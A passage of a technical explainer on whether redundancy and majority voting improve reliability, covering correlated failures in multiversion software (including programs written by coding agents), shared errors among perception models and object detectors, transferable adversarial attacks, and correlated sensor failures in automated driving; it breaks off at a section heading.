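The next table uses invented figures. In every row, the average program fails on 1,000 inputs in a million. The rows differ only in how much the difficulty varies from input to input.

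| Proportion of inputs that are hard | Proportion of programs that fail on a hard input | Failures per million, three programs voting | Failures per million, five programs voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 3 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 10% | 280 | 86 |
| 0.2% | 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.125% | 80% | 1,120 | 1,178 |

The programs in the first row fail independently. In the last row, most programs get the hard inputs wrong, so voting is less reliable than using a single program, and adding more programs makes it even less reliable.

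Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies across inputs in real software, so they assumed a distribution that seemed reasonable to them. In it, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and the hardest inputs cause at most a tenth of programs to fail. Under this assumption, majority voting among five programs cuts the failure rate about a hundredfold, while the independence formula gives a reduction of more than a hundred thousandfold. Getting below one failure in a billion takes seventeen programs, compared with five if failures were independent.

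### Making the programs differ on purpose

If two teams use different methods, the inputs that are hard for one may be easy for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to cover this. Each method now has its own difficulty function, and the variance in the formula becomes the covariance between the two:

P(both fail) = mean of θ_A × mean of θ_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

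A covariance can be negative. In the example where 1% of inputs are hard, if the second method has trouble with a different 1%, the two programs never fail together, which is better than if they failed independently.

This is the best theoretical argument for requiring different tools and algorithms, as Airbus does to some extent, instead of just keeping the teams apart. But a designer cannot use it to work out which methods have opposite weaknesses. For a two-out-of-three vote, Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for dividing methods among the programs, except under conditions that nobody can check in practice. Some difficulties are also inherent in the problem, so a new programming language will not remove them.

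### Forty-eight programs by AI agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI systems that write and test code themselves. They gave the original specification to five such systems, running 23 models in total, and asked each model for one program each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

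If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have been expected to fail on the same input for about 115 inputs. This happened on 429. Ron and colleagues then took a majority vote in each of the 17,296 possible trios of programs. The mean number of failures per million fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio.

The 48 programs form 48 × 47 ÷ 2 = 1,128 pairs. If the programs failed independently, the 115.36 expected coincident failures would average about 0.1 per pair. A trio contains three pairs, and its vote fails when at least two of its programs fail, so the average trio would fail about 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 times in a million.

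The same calculation for the 1986 programs gives about one failure per trio.

| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs with no failures in a million inputs | 6 | 27 |
| Mean failures per program | About 700 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed, if independent | About 126 | 115 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed, observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Mean failures per voting trio, if independent | About 1 | 0.3 |
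| Mean failures per voting trio, observed | About 40 | 131 |

Voting made the students' programs about 17 times more reliable on average, but the agents' programs only three times more reliable, even though the agents' coincident failures were closer to the expected number. This is possible because the count of coincident failures includes each input once, whether two programs fail on it or eighteen.

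The published totals for the agents' 48 programs fit exactly if 18 of them all failed on the same 419 inputs and two others both failed on another ten. On those 419 inputs, θ, the fraction of programs that fail, was therefore 18/48, or 37.5%. A random trio has a 31% chance of containing at least two of the 18, so voting cut the average number of failures on these inputs only from 157 per program to 131 per trio. The programs also averaged another 230 failures each, nearly all of them not shared with any other program. A single very poor program caused most of these, and voting removed almost all of them.

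The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which two of the conditions require. Many programs calculated the circle through all three points, but a much smaller circle can contain them if they form a long, flat triangle. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the shared errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits a smaller group of failures, where the wording about angles was ambiguous, but the circle mistake looks more like a mathematical error.

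This was one small program, with only one attempt for each combination of model and language. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, using 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models and five languages. They left out problems that were very easy or very hard for the models, and discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests.

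Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement expected if they failed independently, and voting among five achieved 44%. A single program passed every test 88% of the time, and a vote of five did so 91% of the time. Mixing models helped most, since three programs from the same model achieved only 27% of the expected improvement. Mixing languages helped less, and changing the prompt made almost no difference, even when it asked for an unconventional solution.

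A score of 0.43 can make voting look safer than it is. If voting removes 99% of failures and independence would have removed 99.9999%, the score is 0.99, yet the system fails 10,000 times as often as the formula predicts. By this kind of measure, the three-program systems in Ron and colleagues' experiment achieved about two-thirds of the expected improvement, but they failed some 400 times as often as independent programs would have.

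### Agreement on the wrong definition

Two programs can also agree because they share the same misunderstanding. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (Rovai, 2026) describes software that compared two catalogues of satellites and other objects in orbit. It calculated each result by two routes, in different programming languages, and stopped if they disagreed. Both routes found 932 objects that one catalogue listed as still in orbit and the other did not, but the correct number was about 220. Both had used the same list of status codes, which treated some objects, such as those that had docked with another spacecraft, as still in orbit.

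Rovai then showed the faulty code to three AI models and asked for an independent check. Of the 75 checks they wrote, 72 repeated the error. When the models were also given the catalogue's own definitions of the codes, 29 out of 30 checks were still wrong. This is a single case, and the request encouraged the models to reuse the code they were shown. But the flight computers on Qantas 72 had a similar weakness, a gap in the specification that both lanes shared.

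### Several versions or one good one?

According to Ron and colleagues, Les Hatton argued in a 1997 article, *N-Version Design Versus One Good Version*, that several versions can be worth having even if they do not fail independently. This is attractive because, on the 1986 figures, a team with one program would have to make it about 17 times more reliable to match the average trio.

Reducing a program's failure rate becomes harder as the program improves, because testing tends to find the frequent faults first. Littlewood and colleagues cite data from large IBM systems in which a third of the faults each appeared only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Using several versions also protects against a bad one. The worst program written by an AI agent failed 10,469 times in a million, but no trio failed more than 419 times.

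The first argument for a single version is that these figures compare a trio with an average program, when the real alternative is one program that has had the whole budget spent on it. Knight and Leveson complained that only one of the university experiments had compared N-version programming with other uses of the money, such as more thorough testing or formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification).

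The AI experiments give some support to this side. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, no combination of models beat the best single model, which passed every test 98% of the time. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, all the accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex handled the million inputs without a failure. Choosing Codex would have been better than voting among random trios, though nobody could have known this without running the tests.

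Keeping teams apart can also make mistakes in the requirements harder to catch. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against separate programs for the 777 because they would have restricted the communication between its software and system engineers that helps catch such mistakes. Coding agents make extra programs cheap to produce, but someone still has to write a specification clear enough for every version, and a mistake in it will affect them all.

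A threefold or seventeenfold improvement may well justify the cost for ordinary software, but for a flight control system it is difficult to prove how large the improvement is. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can establish independence at the very low failure rates such systems need. A manufacturer therefore cannot multiply the failure rates of two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and claim that they will fail together only once in ten billion hours. According to Littlewood and colleagues, the certification of the Airbus A320, A330 and A340 did not rely on their use of different programs.

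## Does voting among perception models remove their errors?

Voting removes errors that perception models make separately, but not errors they share, and models trained on similar data share many. A perception model is a program trained on labelled examples to recognise things such as pedestrians and road signs in sensor data. In recent tests on driving images, a simple majority vote among three different models did slightly worse than the best of the three. More refined ways of combining the models sometimes did slightly better.

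Engineers can check a flight control program against a specification, though the specification itself may contain mistakes. Nobody can specify exactly which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian, so developers train perception models on examples instead. A model can be wrong about an unfamiliar scene even when its hardware works and its code does what the programmers intended.

### Wrong without a fault

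ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but a driving function is not good enough for the situation. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) applies the standard's chain of causes to neural networks. Suppose a pedestrian is crossing with the low sun behind them. The glare is a triggering condition. It exposes a functional insufficiency, a weakness the model has had since training, perhaps because few of its examples showed people against the light. The model fails to detect the pedestrian, and the car may not brake.

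Three copies of this model would all miss the pedestrian if they received the same image, just as three copies of a program would share a design fault. Using three different models helps only where their weaknesses differ. Some scenes, such as a distant figure in fog, are hard for all of them, as some inputs are hard for every programmer to handle correctly.

TMR also treats a channel that disagrees with the other two as faulty, but when the channels are perception models, the one that disagrees may be the only one that is right.

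### Three models that are each wrong 5% of the time

Suppose three models each misjudge 5% of images. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong on 3 × 0.05² − 2 × 0.05³ of the images, which is about 0.7%, or a seventh of each model's error rate.

Now suppose that a fifth of each model's errors are common to all three and the rest are independent. The common errors affect 1% of all images, and the vote is wrong on all of them. On about another 0.5%, two models happen to make independent errors, so the vote is wrong on about 1.5% of images in total, twice as many as if all errors were independent.

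| Share of each model's errors common to all | Majority of three wrong | Majority of five wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| A fifth | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| Half | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| All | 5% | 5% |

The arithmetic is the same as in the beta-factor model. If a fifth of the errors are common to all the models, adding more models cannot bring the error rate below 1%.

These errors are counted per image, and one missed detection does not necessarily cause an accident, because a car receives many images of the same pedestrian and may detect the person in the next one. But successive images are very similar, so a model that misses someone once is likely to miss them again.

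### How alike are the models' errors?

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called error consistency to show whether two models are wrong about the same images. It compares how often they are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance:

error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models are each right on 95% of images and their errors are independent, they agree, meaning that both are right or both are wrong, on 90.5% of images. If they instead agree on 98%, their error consistency is (0.98 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.79, and they are both wrong on 4% of images instead of 0.25%. A value of 0 means that errors coincide only as often as they would by chance, and 1 means that the two models are wrong on exactly the same images. In the example where a fifth of the errors are common,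 the value is about 0.19.

Geirhos and colleagues tested sixteen networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found that the networks' errors were more alike than those of different people. They measured this similarity on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On images reduced to outlines, the highest value was 0.79, between a network with 121 layers and one with 18 from a different family. They concluded that combining such networks might be less effective than hoped.

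A year later, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues extended the comparison to 52 models in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), including some with very different designs and training methods. Most still made similar errors. The researchers suggested this was because any sufficiently flexible model learns the same shortcuts from the same data, such as recognising an object by its texture instead of its shape.

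They tested this by changing the design and the training data separately. Two networks of different designs, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, were trained on the same photographs. Their error consistency ranged from 0.56 to 0.74 across five kinds of altered image. For two ResNet-50 networks, one of them trained on images with painted textures, it ranged from 0.09 to 0.67. Changing the training data reduced error consistency more than changing the design did on all five kinds of image, though only slightly on silhouettes (0.67 against 0.71).

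If three models were each wrong 5% of the time with an error consistency of 0.6, and any error shared by two was also made by the third, voting would reduce the error rate only to about 3%. This estimate is a rough guide at best, because the 2021 figures come from deliberately unusual images rather than ordinary driving scenes.

Later work supports the overall picture but makes comparisons between particular models less certain. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) showed that for two equally accurate models, error consistency is the proportion of answers that one would have to copy from the other, answering independently the rest of the time, to produce the same overlap. They also found that many reported differences between vision models are not statistically significant. Even with 400 images, the uncertainty in a value can span about 0.2.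 A model that is 95% accurate makes only about 20 errors on 400 images, so an engineer needs a large test set to choose the least similar pair of good models.

Some kinds of model do make different errors. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) reports that ordinary classifiers, which learn only to tell categories apart, make similar errors to each other, while classifiers built from image generators make errors more like those of people. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) found that two convolutional networks made strongly correlated errors on small photographs, but that these errors correlated only weakly with those of other kinds of algorithm. They trained the models on just 2,000 images and did not try to optimise their accuracy, so the result may not hold for models good enough to use in a car.

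More accurate models do not necessarily make more independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two language models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% to 60% of the time, and that the errors of more accurate models were more alike.

### Shared labels

Developers often train different detectors on the same public image collections, so the detectors learn from the same labelling mistakes. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had people search four widely used collections again for every visible object. At least eleven people then judged what each object was, and experts examined a sample of the images for objects the original labels had missed. The original labels omitted 41.5% of visible objects in KITTI and 11.1% in Cityscapes, both collections of street scenes.

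The KITTI figure is so high partly because it includes areas that the original labellers marked to be ignored. Many of the missing objects were also small or partly hidden. Missing objects that were at least 40 pixels high and that the new labellers identified with confidence amounted to 2.4% of the original number of labels in KITTI and 3.6% in Cityscapes.

Models trained on the same labels can all learn to treat a real object as background if its label is missing. Missing labels can also hide the resulting error. If three detectors all miss an unlabelled pedestrian, a test against those labels records no error, and if one detector does report the pedestrian, the test counts a false alarm. Penquitt and colleagues found that better labels changed the models' scores but left their ranking largely the same. They did not measure how often models miss the same objects because of shared labels,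 and their new labels still omitted 11.6% of the objects in KITTI.

### Matching detections before counting votes

Votes are easy to count when each model names a single road sign. An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class, such as "pedestrian" or "car", and a confidence score. Two correct detectors rarely draw exactly the same box, so the voter must first match the boxes that refer to the same object.

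The usual method requires two boxes to have the same class and enough overlap. Overlap is measured by intersection over union, which is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. The required minimum is commonly 0.5.

Suppose one detector draws a box 40 pixels wide and 100 high around a pedestrian, and another draws a box of the same size 10 pixels to the right. The boxes share 3,000 of the 5,000 pixels they cover, an overlap ratio of 0.6, so they count as two votes for one pedestrian. If the second box is 15 pixels to the right, they share 2,500 of 5,500 pixels, a ratio of 0.45, and the voter treats them as different objects with one vote each. A majority rule among three detectors may then discard both boxes, although two detectors found the pedestrian. The same can happen if one detector labels the person a pedestrian and another a cyclist.

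After matching, the system can accept an object if any detector reports it, if a majority do, or only if all do. The next table uses invented figures for three detectors. Each misses 5% of pedestrians and reports a pedestrian who isn't there in 1% of empty scenes. The false reports are independent and, for simplicity, match whenever they occur together.

| Rule | Pedestrians missed, independent misses | Pedestrians missed, a fifth of misses common | Empty scenes with a false pedestrian |
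|---|---|---|---|
| Any detector | 0.01% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 1.5% | 0.03% |
| All three | 14.3% | 12.5% | 0.0001% |

A majority rule discards a pedestrian detection made by only one of the three models, even if it is correct. That model may have been the only one trained on enough night-time images to recognise someone in dark clothing. Accepting any single detection would prevent this error, but the car would also brake for a false detection by any of the three models, and braking hard on a motorway for no reason can cause a rear-end collision. The car could respond in stages, for example by slowing gently after one detection and braking hard after two, but it would then stop later when a single detection was correct.

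The number of false alarms depends heavily on which detectors the system combines. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) compared four detectors on forest images that contained no people. At the same confidence threshold and without extra training for the task, one detector reported no people, two reported people in 27% and 43% of the images, and the fourth produced about 21 false detections per image. A system that accepted any detection from these four would have a false alarm in every image.

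A majority vote might not remove all of these false alarms either, because detectors that mistake the same rucksack for a person can outvote one that does not. For three detectors, one of them tested after extra training, 63% to 79% of the people they falsely detected overlapped objects the researchers had labelled as belongings.

### Object detectors in a simulated town

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, tested these rules on 2,000 images from each of five cameras on a car in the driving simulator CARLA. The labels come from the simulator's own object positions, so they do not depend on human labellers. One set of tests ran up to five different detectors on the central camera's image, and another ran a single detector on images from up to five cameras.

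They first looked at the errors without choosing a voting rule. For each image, they listed every real object and every false detection made by any model. A model was wrong about an item if it missed a real object or reported a false one. No voting rule can recover a correct answer that none of the models gave, so the errors they all share limit what voting can achieve. All three rules keep a correct answer that every model gave, so the items they all got right set a lower limit.

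Three detectors (YOLOv8n, RT-DETR and RetinaNet) were all wrong about 7% of items, and at least one was wrong about 30%. Voting could therefore get 70% to 93% of items right, depending on the rule. With five detectors, the range widened to 63% to 96%.

The published figures also show that some items were harder than others. RetinaNet was wrong about at most a quarter of all items, but about roughly 70% of those that both YOLOv8n and RT-DETR got wrong. If its errors had been independent of theirs, it would have corrected at least three-quarters of these shared errors, but it corrected fewer than a third.

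Nagao and Machida then scored each voting rule by mean average precision. This score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more objects and gives real objects higher confidence than false ones. The best single detector, RetinaNet, scored 0.588.

| Detectors | Accept any | At least half | All must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n alone | 0.522 | 0.522 | 0.522 |
| Three | 0.584 | 0.560 | 0.481 |
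| Four | 0.588 | 0.609 | 0.493 |
| Five | 0.563 | 0.559 | 0.410 |

With three detectors, the majority vote was better than YOLOv8n alone but worse than RetinaNet alone. With four, it beat every single detector. This improvement came partly from a more lenient rule, because an object needed at least half of the votes, and two out of four were enough. Adding the fifth and weakest detector, SSD, also raised the requirement to three votes, and the score fell back to 0.559.

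Choosing the three detectors more carefully did not raise the majority vote's score above RetinaNet's. Nagao and Machida tried all 35 possible trios from a pool of seven detectors, and the best majority score was 0.571. Accepting every object reported by at least one detector scored higher than majority voting in 31 of the 35 trios and reached 0.593 in the best. The higher score doesn't show that this rule is safer for a car, because the metric, mean average precision, penalises false detections only lightly if their confidence is low. *LFA* (2026), a paper on monitoring detectors while they run, points out that an average can also hide individual missed objects.

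Differences in design reduced shared errors. Three detectors from the YOLO family were all wrong on 13% of items, compared with 5% for the most varied trio. But the varied trio included SSD, and the trio's majority vote scored only 0.557. Replacing a good detector with a weaker one whose design differs more from the others may lose as much accuracy as the variety gains.

Majority voting can also discard correct answers in tasks other than vision. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen language models on legal questions. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer.

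Adding cameras lowered the score with every rule. With the majority rule, it fell from 0.522 with the central camera to 0.402 with three cameras and 0.374 with five. This is weak evidence against using several cameras, because the test defined the correct answers by what the central camera could see.

If a parallel camera is 30 cm to one side, a pedestrian's box shifts in the image by the equivalent of 30 cm at the pedestrian's distance. For someone 50 cm wide, the overlap between the two boxes is only 0.25 at any distance, so a correct detection counts as wrong. For a car 1.8 metres wide seen from behind, the overlap is 0.71, which is enough to match. A real system could correct for its cameras' positions. The extra views did contain useful information, since the share of items that at least one view got right rose from 81% to 90%.

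All these results come from one simulated town. Nagao and Machida also did not test methods that average overlapping boxes, which might combine the detectors better than counting votes.

### Weighted votes on traffic signs

A voter can also take into account each model's reliability and its confidence in its answer. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) compared several such methods on photographs of German traffic signs, using three networks (AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0) trained on the same images.

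One method, soft voting, adds up the probabilities that the models give to each sign. Suppose two models each give "80" a probability of 0.50 and "30" a probability of 0.45, while the third gives "30" a probability of 0.95. A majority vote selects "80". Soft voting selects "30", because its total is 1.85 and the total for "80" is at most 1.05. This helps if the more confident model is usually right, but a model can also give a high probability to the wrong sign.

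Gao and colleagues also gave each model a weight based on how dangerous its errors were. Mistaking a speed limit of 30 for one of 80 counted ten times as much as a minor error, and confusing two similar warning signs did not count. They used half of the test images to set the weights and the other half, about 6,300 images, to test the system.

They then repeated the test on images altered by adversarial attacks, which make small changes that a person would hardly notice but that lead a model to a wrong answer. The table gives results for the more effective of their two attack methods, at its lower strength.

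| System | Correct, normal images | Correct, attacked images | Severe errors, normal images | Severe errors, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.3% | 46.9% | 33 | 539 |
| VGG16 | 97.3% | 56.8% | 20 | 195 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 98.2% | 55.5% | 16 | 118 |
| Majority vote | 97.9% | 61.7% | 16 | 338 |
| Weighted vote | 98.2% | 60.7% | 16 | 62 |
| Weighted soft vote | 98.4% | 62.2% | 14 | 48 |

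The majority vote was wrong on 2.1% of normal images. If the three models had failed independently, at least two would have been wrong on only about 0.3% of images, so the vote's error rate was at least seven times as high as it would have been. The weighted soft vote beat the best single model by only about 12 images out of 6,300.

Majority voting appears to help more against the attack, since it was right more often than any single model. But it made almost three times as many severe errors as EfficientNetB0, probably because the system used the answer of AlexNet, the weakest model, when all three disagreed. A safer fallback would be the best model's answer, or no answer if the car can slow down.

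The published figures also raise doubts about how much of the improvement under attack came from voting. On normal images, the weighted vote gave the same results as EfficientNetB0. This is expected, because EfficientNetB0 had a weight of 0.573 in an earlier run, more than the other two models combined, so it would win every vote. The two should also match when tested on the same attacked images, but the table gives accuracies of 60.7% and 55.5%. Most likely, each single model was tested on images designed to defeat it, while the voting systems were tested on a different set. If so, majority voting improved accuracy by only about one percentage point, and weighted soft voting by about 1.5.

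The results were less favourable to majority voting on a second dataset, of Arabic traffic signs. Under the same kind of attack, the majority vote was right 91.0% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best single model and 93.1% for the weighted soft vote.

### Attacks that carry over between models

An attacker may not need access to every model in the vote, because an image or object designed to fool one model often fools others. Geirhos and colleagues suggested in 2021 that models that rely on the same shortcuts would share this vulnerability.

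*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had already reported that altered signs, made without access to the target system, consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving conditions.

More recent work has extended this to object detectors. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), patterns designed against one detector lowered the confidence of other detectors by 39% to 52% on average, although the results for stop signs varied. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) found that attacks transferred between pedestrian detectors with quite different designs. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that, in driving scenes, patterns still affected unfamiliar detectors after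 the researchers printed and photographed them.

The usual reliability calculation does not apply to such attacks because it assumes that failures occur by chance. An attacker chooses an input because it makes models fail, and can try many before using one. Using different models can still make the attack harder, since a pattern that works well on one detector may work poorly on another. The effect on a vote also depends on each detector's confidence threshold for reporting an object. If an attack lowers a detector's confidence in a pedestrian from 0.9 to 0.4, the detector still reports the pedestrian at a threshold of 0.25, but not at 0.5.

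## Do different sensors and separate checkers restore independence?

Different kinds of sensor probably fail together less often than several models that share one camera image, but the available evidence does not show that the sensors' failures are independent. If just 1% of one subsystem's failures also affect the other, joint failures can be hundreds of times more common than the product of the two failure rates. A separate checker can catch some of these errors if it doesn't rely on the same incorrect information about the road.

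Many automated cars combine cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Cameras capture the colour and fine detail needed to read signs and traffic lights, but glare and darkness degrade the picture. Radar works in the dark and in most bad weather, but reflections from irrelevant metal objects can cause false readings. Designers hope that whatever interferes with one sensor will leave the others working.

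### Multiplying failure rates

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) based an argument about testing on this hope in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and automated driving systems. They estimated that human driving causes about one fatal accident per million hours, and reasoned that society would expect automated cars to be a thousand times safer, with one per billion hours. Testing for that rate would take on the order of a billion hours of driving, or about 30 billion miles, which would require 3.3 million cars to drive for a year.

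They proposed building three subsystems instead, each using a different technology. Each one decides whether the current situation is dangerous, and the car follows the majority. Suppose that in any hour, each subsystem has a probability p of missing a danger and the same probability of reporting a serious danger that isn't there. Suppose also that any two subsystems make the same kind of error together at most c times as often as independent ones would. There are three pairs of subsystems and two kinds of error, so the vote goes wrong with a probability of at most

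6cp²

If the errors are independent, c is 1, and the vote meets the target of one in a billion when each subsystem makes each kind of error once in about 77,000 hours. Engineers could then test each subsystem separately on roughly 100,000 hours of recorded driving, a ten-thousandth of the original amount.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave physical reasons for expecting c to be small. Bad weather affects cameras much more than radar, while metal objects cause errors in radar but not in cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but the researchers expected it to cause opposite errors, with the camera missing real objects and the lidar reporting false ones because fog reflects its light.

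Mobileye later built one test car that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone, aiming to combine the two subsystems. Its safety methodology gives the probability of missing a critical object as the product of each subsystem's probability of missing it. According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, validation then takes tens of thousands of hours of data, compared with hundreds of millions for a system that merges the sensor data first. Mobileye's *AV Safety Demands True Redundancy* gives a smaller reduction, because it puts the merged system's requirement at millions of hours.

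According to an article on MacSurfer, if two subsystems each make an error less than once in 30,000 hours, the combination should do so no more than once in 30,000 × 30,000 hours, or about a billion. The article also questions whether the two subsystems fail independently.

Multiplying hourly rates in this way treats each hour as a single trial, but how often failures overlap depends on how long they last. If the two subsystems are independent and each failure lasts one second, their failures overlap once in about 1.6 trillion hours. If each failure lasts 100 hours, as an unnoticed loss of calibration might, they overlap once in 4.5 million hours.

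Keeping the subsystems separate may also help with training. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz argue in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility* that a single network trained on all the sensors at once tends to rely on the easiest ones to interpret. In their simplified mathematical example, such a network stays at the error rate of a single sensor for a very long time, while three separately trained networks with a majority vote easily reach an error rate proportional to the square of that rate. The example supports training the networks separately, but it assumes independent errors, so it doesn't show that real sensors fail independently.

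### A small overlap outweighs the product

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, examined what happens to the argument without independence. If two subsystems each fail with a small probability p, and their failures have a correlation of ρ, both fail with a probability of about

ρp + p²

For two equally reliable subsystems, ρ equals the error consistency that Geirhos and colleagues measured, so a value of 0 means the failures are independent.

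Suppose a camera subsystem and a radar-lidar subsystem each miss a dangerous object once in 30,000 hours, and the car fails to react only if both miss it.

| Correlation between misses | Both miss the object once in |
|---|---|
| 0 | 900 million hours |
| 0.00003 | 450 million hours |
| 0.01 | 3 million hours |
| 0.1 | 300,000 hours |
| 0.25 | 120,000 hours |
| 0.6 | 50,000 hours |

With a correlation of 0.01, about one in a hundred of the camera's misses has a cause that also affects the radar and lidar. These shared misses are 300 times as common as misses that coincide by chance. The combination is still 100 times better than either subsystem alone, but independence would make it 30,000 times better.

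The constant c in the 2017 formula allows for some dependence, but it grows if the subsystems become more reliable while their correlation stays the same. With one error in 77,000 hours and a correlation of 0.01, c is about 770. The majority vote could then fail as often as once in 1.3 million hours instead of once in a billion hours.

Measuring the correlation does not save much testing either, because the only direct evidence about joint failures is how often they happen. To show with 95% confidence that the two subsystems fail together less than once in 900 million hours, engineers would need about 2.7 billion hours without a joint failure, which is as long as a direct test of the whole car would take. Gottschalk and colleagues reached the same conclusion by calculating how many observations it takes to establish a sufficiently low correlation.

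They also estimated how many labelled images it would take to show that a perception system is much safer than German drivers. Under their most favourable assumptions, a direct test needs 1.5 trillion images, which would cost about 1.2 trillion euros to label, a third of Germany's annual economic output. Two independent subsystems would reduce this to 52 million images, but a correlation of 0.01 between them would raise it to 37 billion.

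### What correlations have researchers measured?

Gottschalk and colleagues measured correlations between networks that classified small images of letters, animals and vehicles. Two networks trained on the same images had a correlation of 0.71 to 0.74. Training them on separate sets of images lowered the correlation to between 0.57 and 0.66, while changing their design or starting values made almost no difference.

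They then tried to train the networks to make different mistakes by adding a penalty when one network gave high probability to the other's wrong answer. With a moderate penalty, the correlation on letters fell to about 0.5, and the pair's combined accuracy rose by almost one percentage point from 93.5%. With a very strong penalty, the correlation fell below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy dropped from 91% to about 72%.

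To imitate different sensors, the researchers showed five networks the same three-dimensional digit from different angles. The average correlation was about 0.25, much lower than for networks that saw the same image. Even so, they estimated that correlations like those in their experiments would reduce the amount of test data needed at most tenfold.

Handwritten digits seen from five angles are a poor substitute for a camera and a radar, which measure different physical properties, so the correlation between real sensors could be much lower than 0.25. However, the experiments also left out weather, which can make driving conditions difficult for every sensor at once.

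Suppose fog is present during 1% of driving hours. Each of two subsystems fails once in 100,000 hours in clear conditions and once in 400 hours in fog. Within each kind of weather, their failures are independent. Averaged over all conditions, each subsystem fails about once in 29,000 hours, and multiplying the two average rates gives one joint failure in 820 million hours. But the subsystems actually fail together about once in 16 million hours, almost always in fog. Eckhardt and Lee described the same effect for programs, with difficult inputs instead of difficult weather.

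Engineers can correct for fog by measuring failure rates separately in each kind of weather. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) recommends a more general method, which is to explicitly include in a probability model any influence that affects several errors at once. This works only for influences that engineers have identified and can measure.

### Causes that reach several sensors

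Fog is a more serious problem for lidar than the 2017 argument suggests, because it can hide real objects as well as create false ones. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed faults in cameras, lidar and radar and wrote software to simulate them. In the fog formula they use, when visibility is 100 metres, the light returning from an object 50 metres away is about 2% as strong as in clear air. A camera and a lidar could therefore miss the same pedestrian. Radar is much less sensitive to fog, but water and dirt on its cover weaken its signal, and spray from a lorry can coat all three sensors.

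Vibration or a minor collision can shift the sensors relative to one another. If a sensor turns by one degree and the software doesn't correct for it, an object 100 metres away appears 1.7 metres to one side of its true position, about half the width of a lane. Every sensor may still detect the object, but the software may put it in the wrong lane or treat two detections of it as separate objects. Gradual shifts are especially hard to notice because the system keeps operating as the sensors' measurements diverge.

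Timing errors have a similar effect. Possenti and colleagues simulate delays of up to 0.8 seconds for cameras and lidar and up to two seconds for radar. At 50 km/h, a car travels seven metres in half a second, so an old radar reading and a new camera image can place the same parked car in different positions. If all the sensors use the same faulty clock, their readings can agree and still be out of date.

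A map can be a shared input too. In Mobileye's 2017 design, the map helps convert an object's place in the camera image into a position on the road. If the radar-lidar subsystem used the same map to determine which lane an object was in, an outdated map could cause errors in both subsystems.

Training labels can also cause otherwise unrelated sensors to share errors. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz describe an automatic labelling method that can use an expensive lidar to help find objects in recorded drives. This reduces the need for human labellers, but if the lidar consistently misses some kind of object, a camera network trained on those labels may learn to miss it too.

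Combining sensors can hide a fault in one of them, just as a voter can hide a dead channel. Possenti and colleagues note that many fusion methods compensate for a degraded sensor without identifying it. Their software lets engineers test how a perception system responds to 94 kinds of simulated degradation. But the researchers did not calibrate the severity levels against damaged sensors, so engineers cannot use the simulations to estimate how often several sensors will degrade together.

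### Recalls over objects the car had detected

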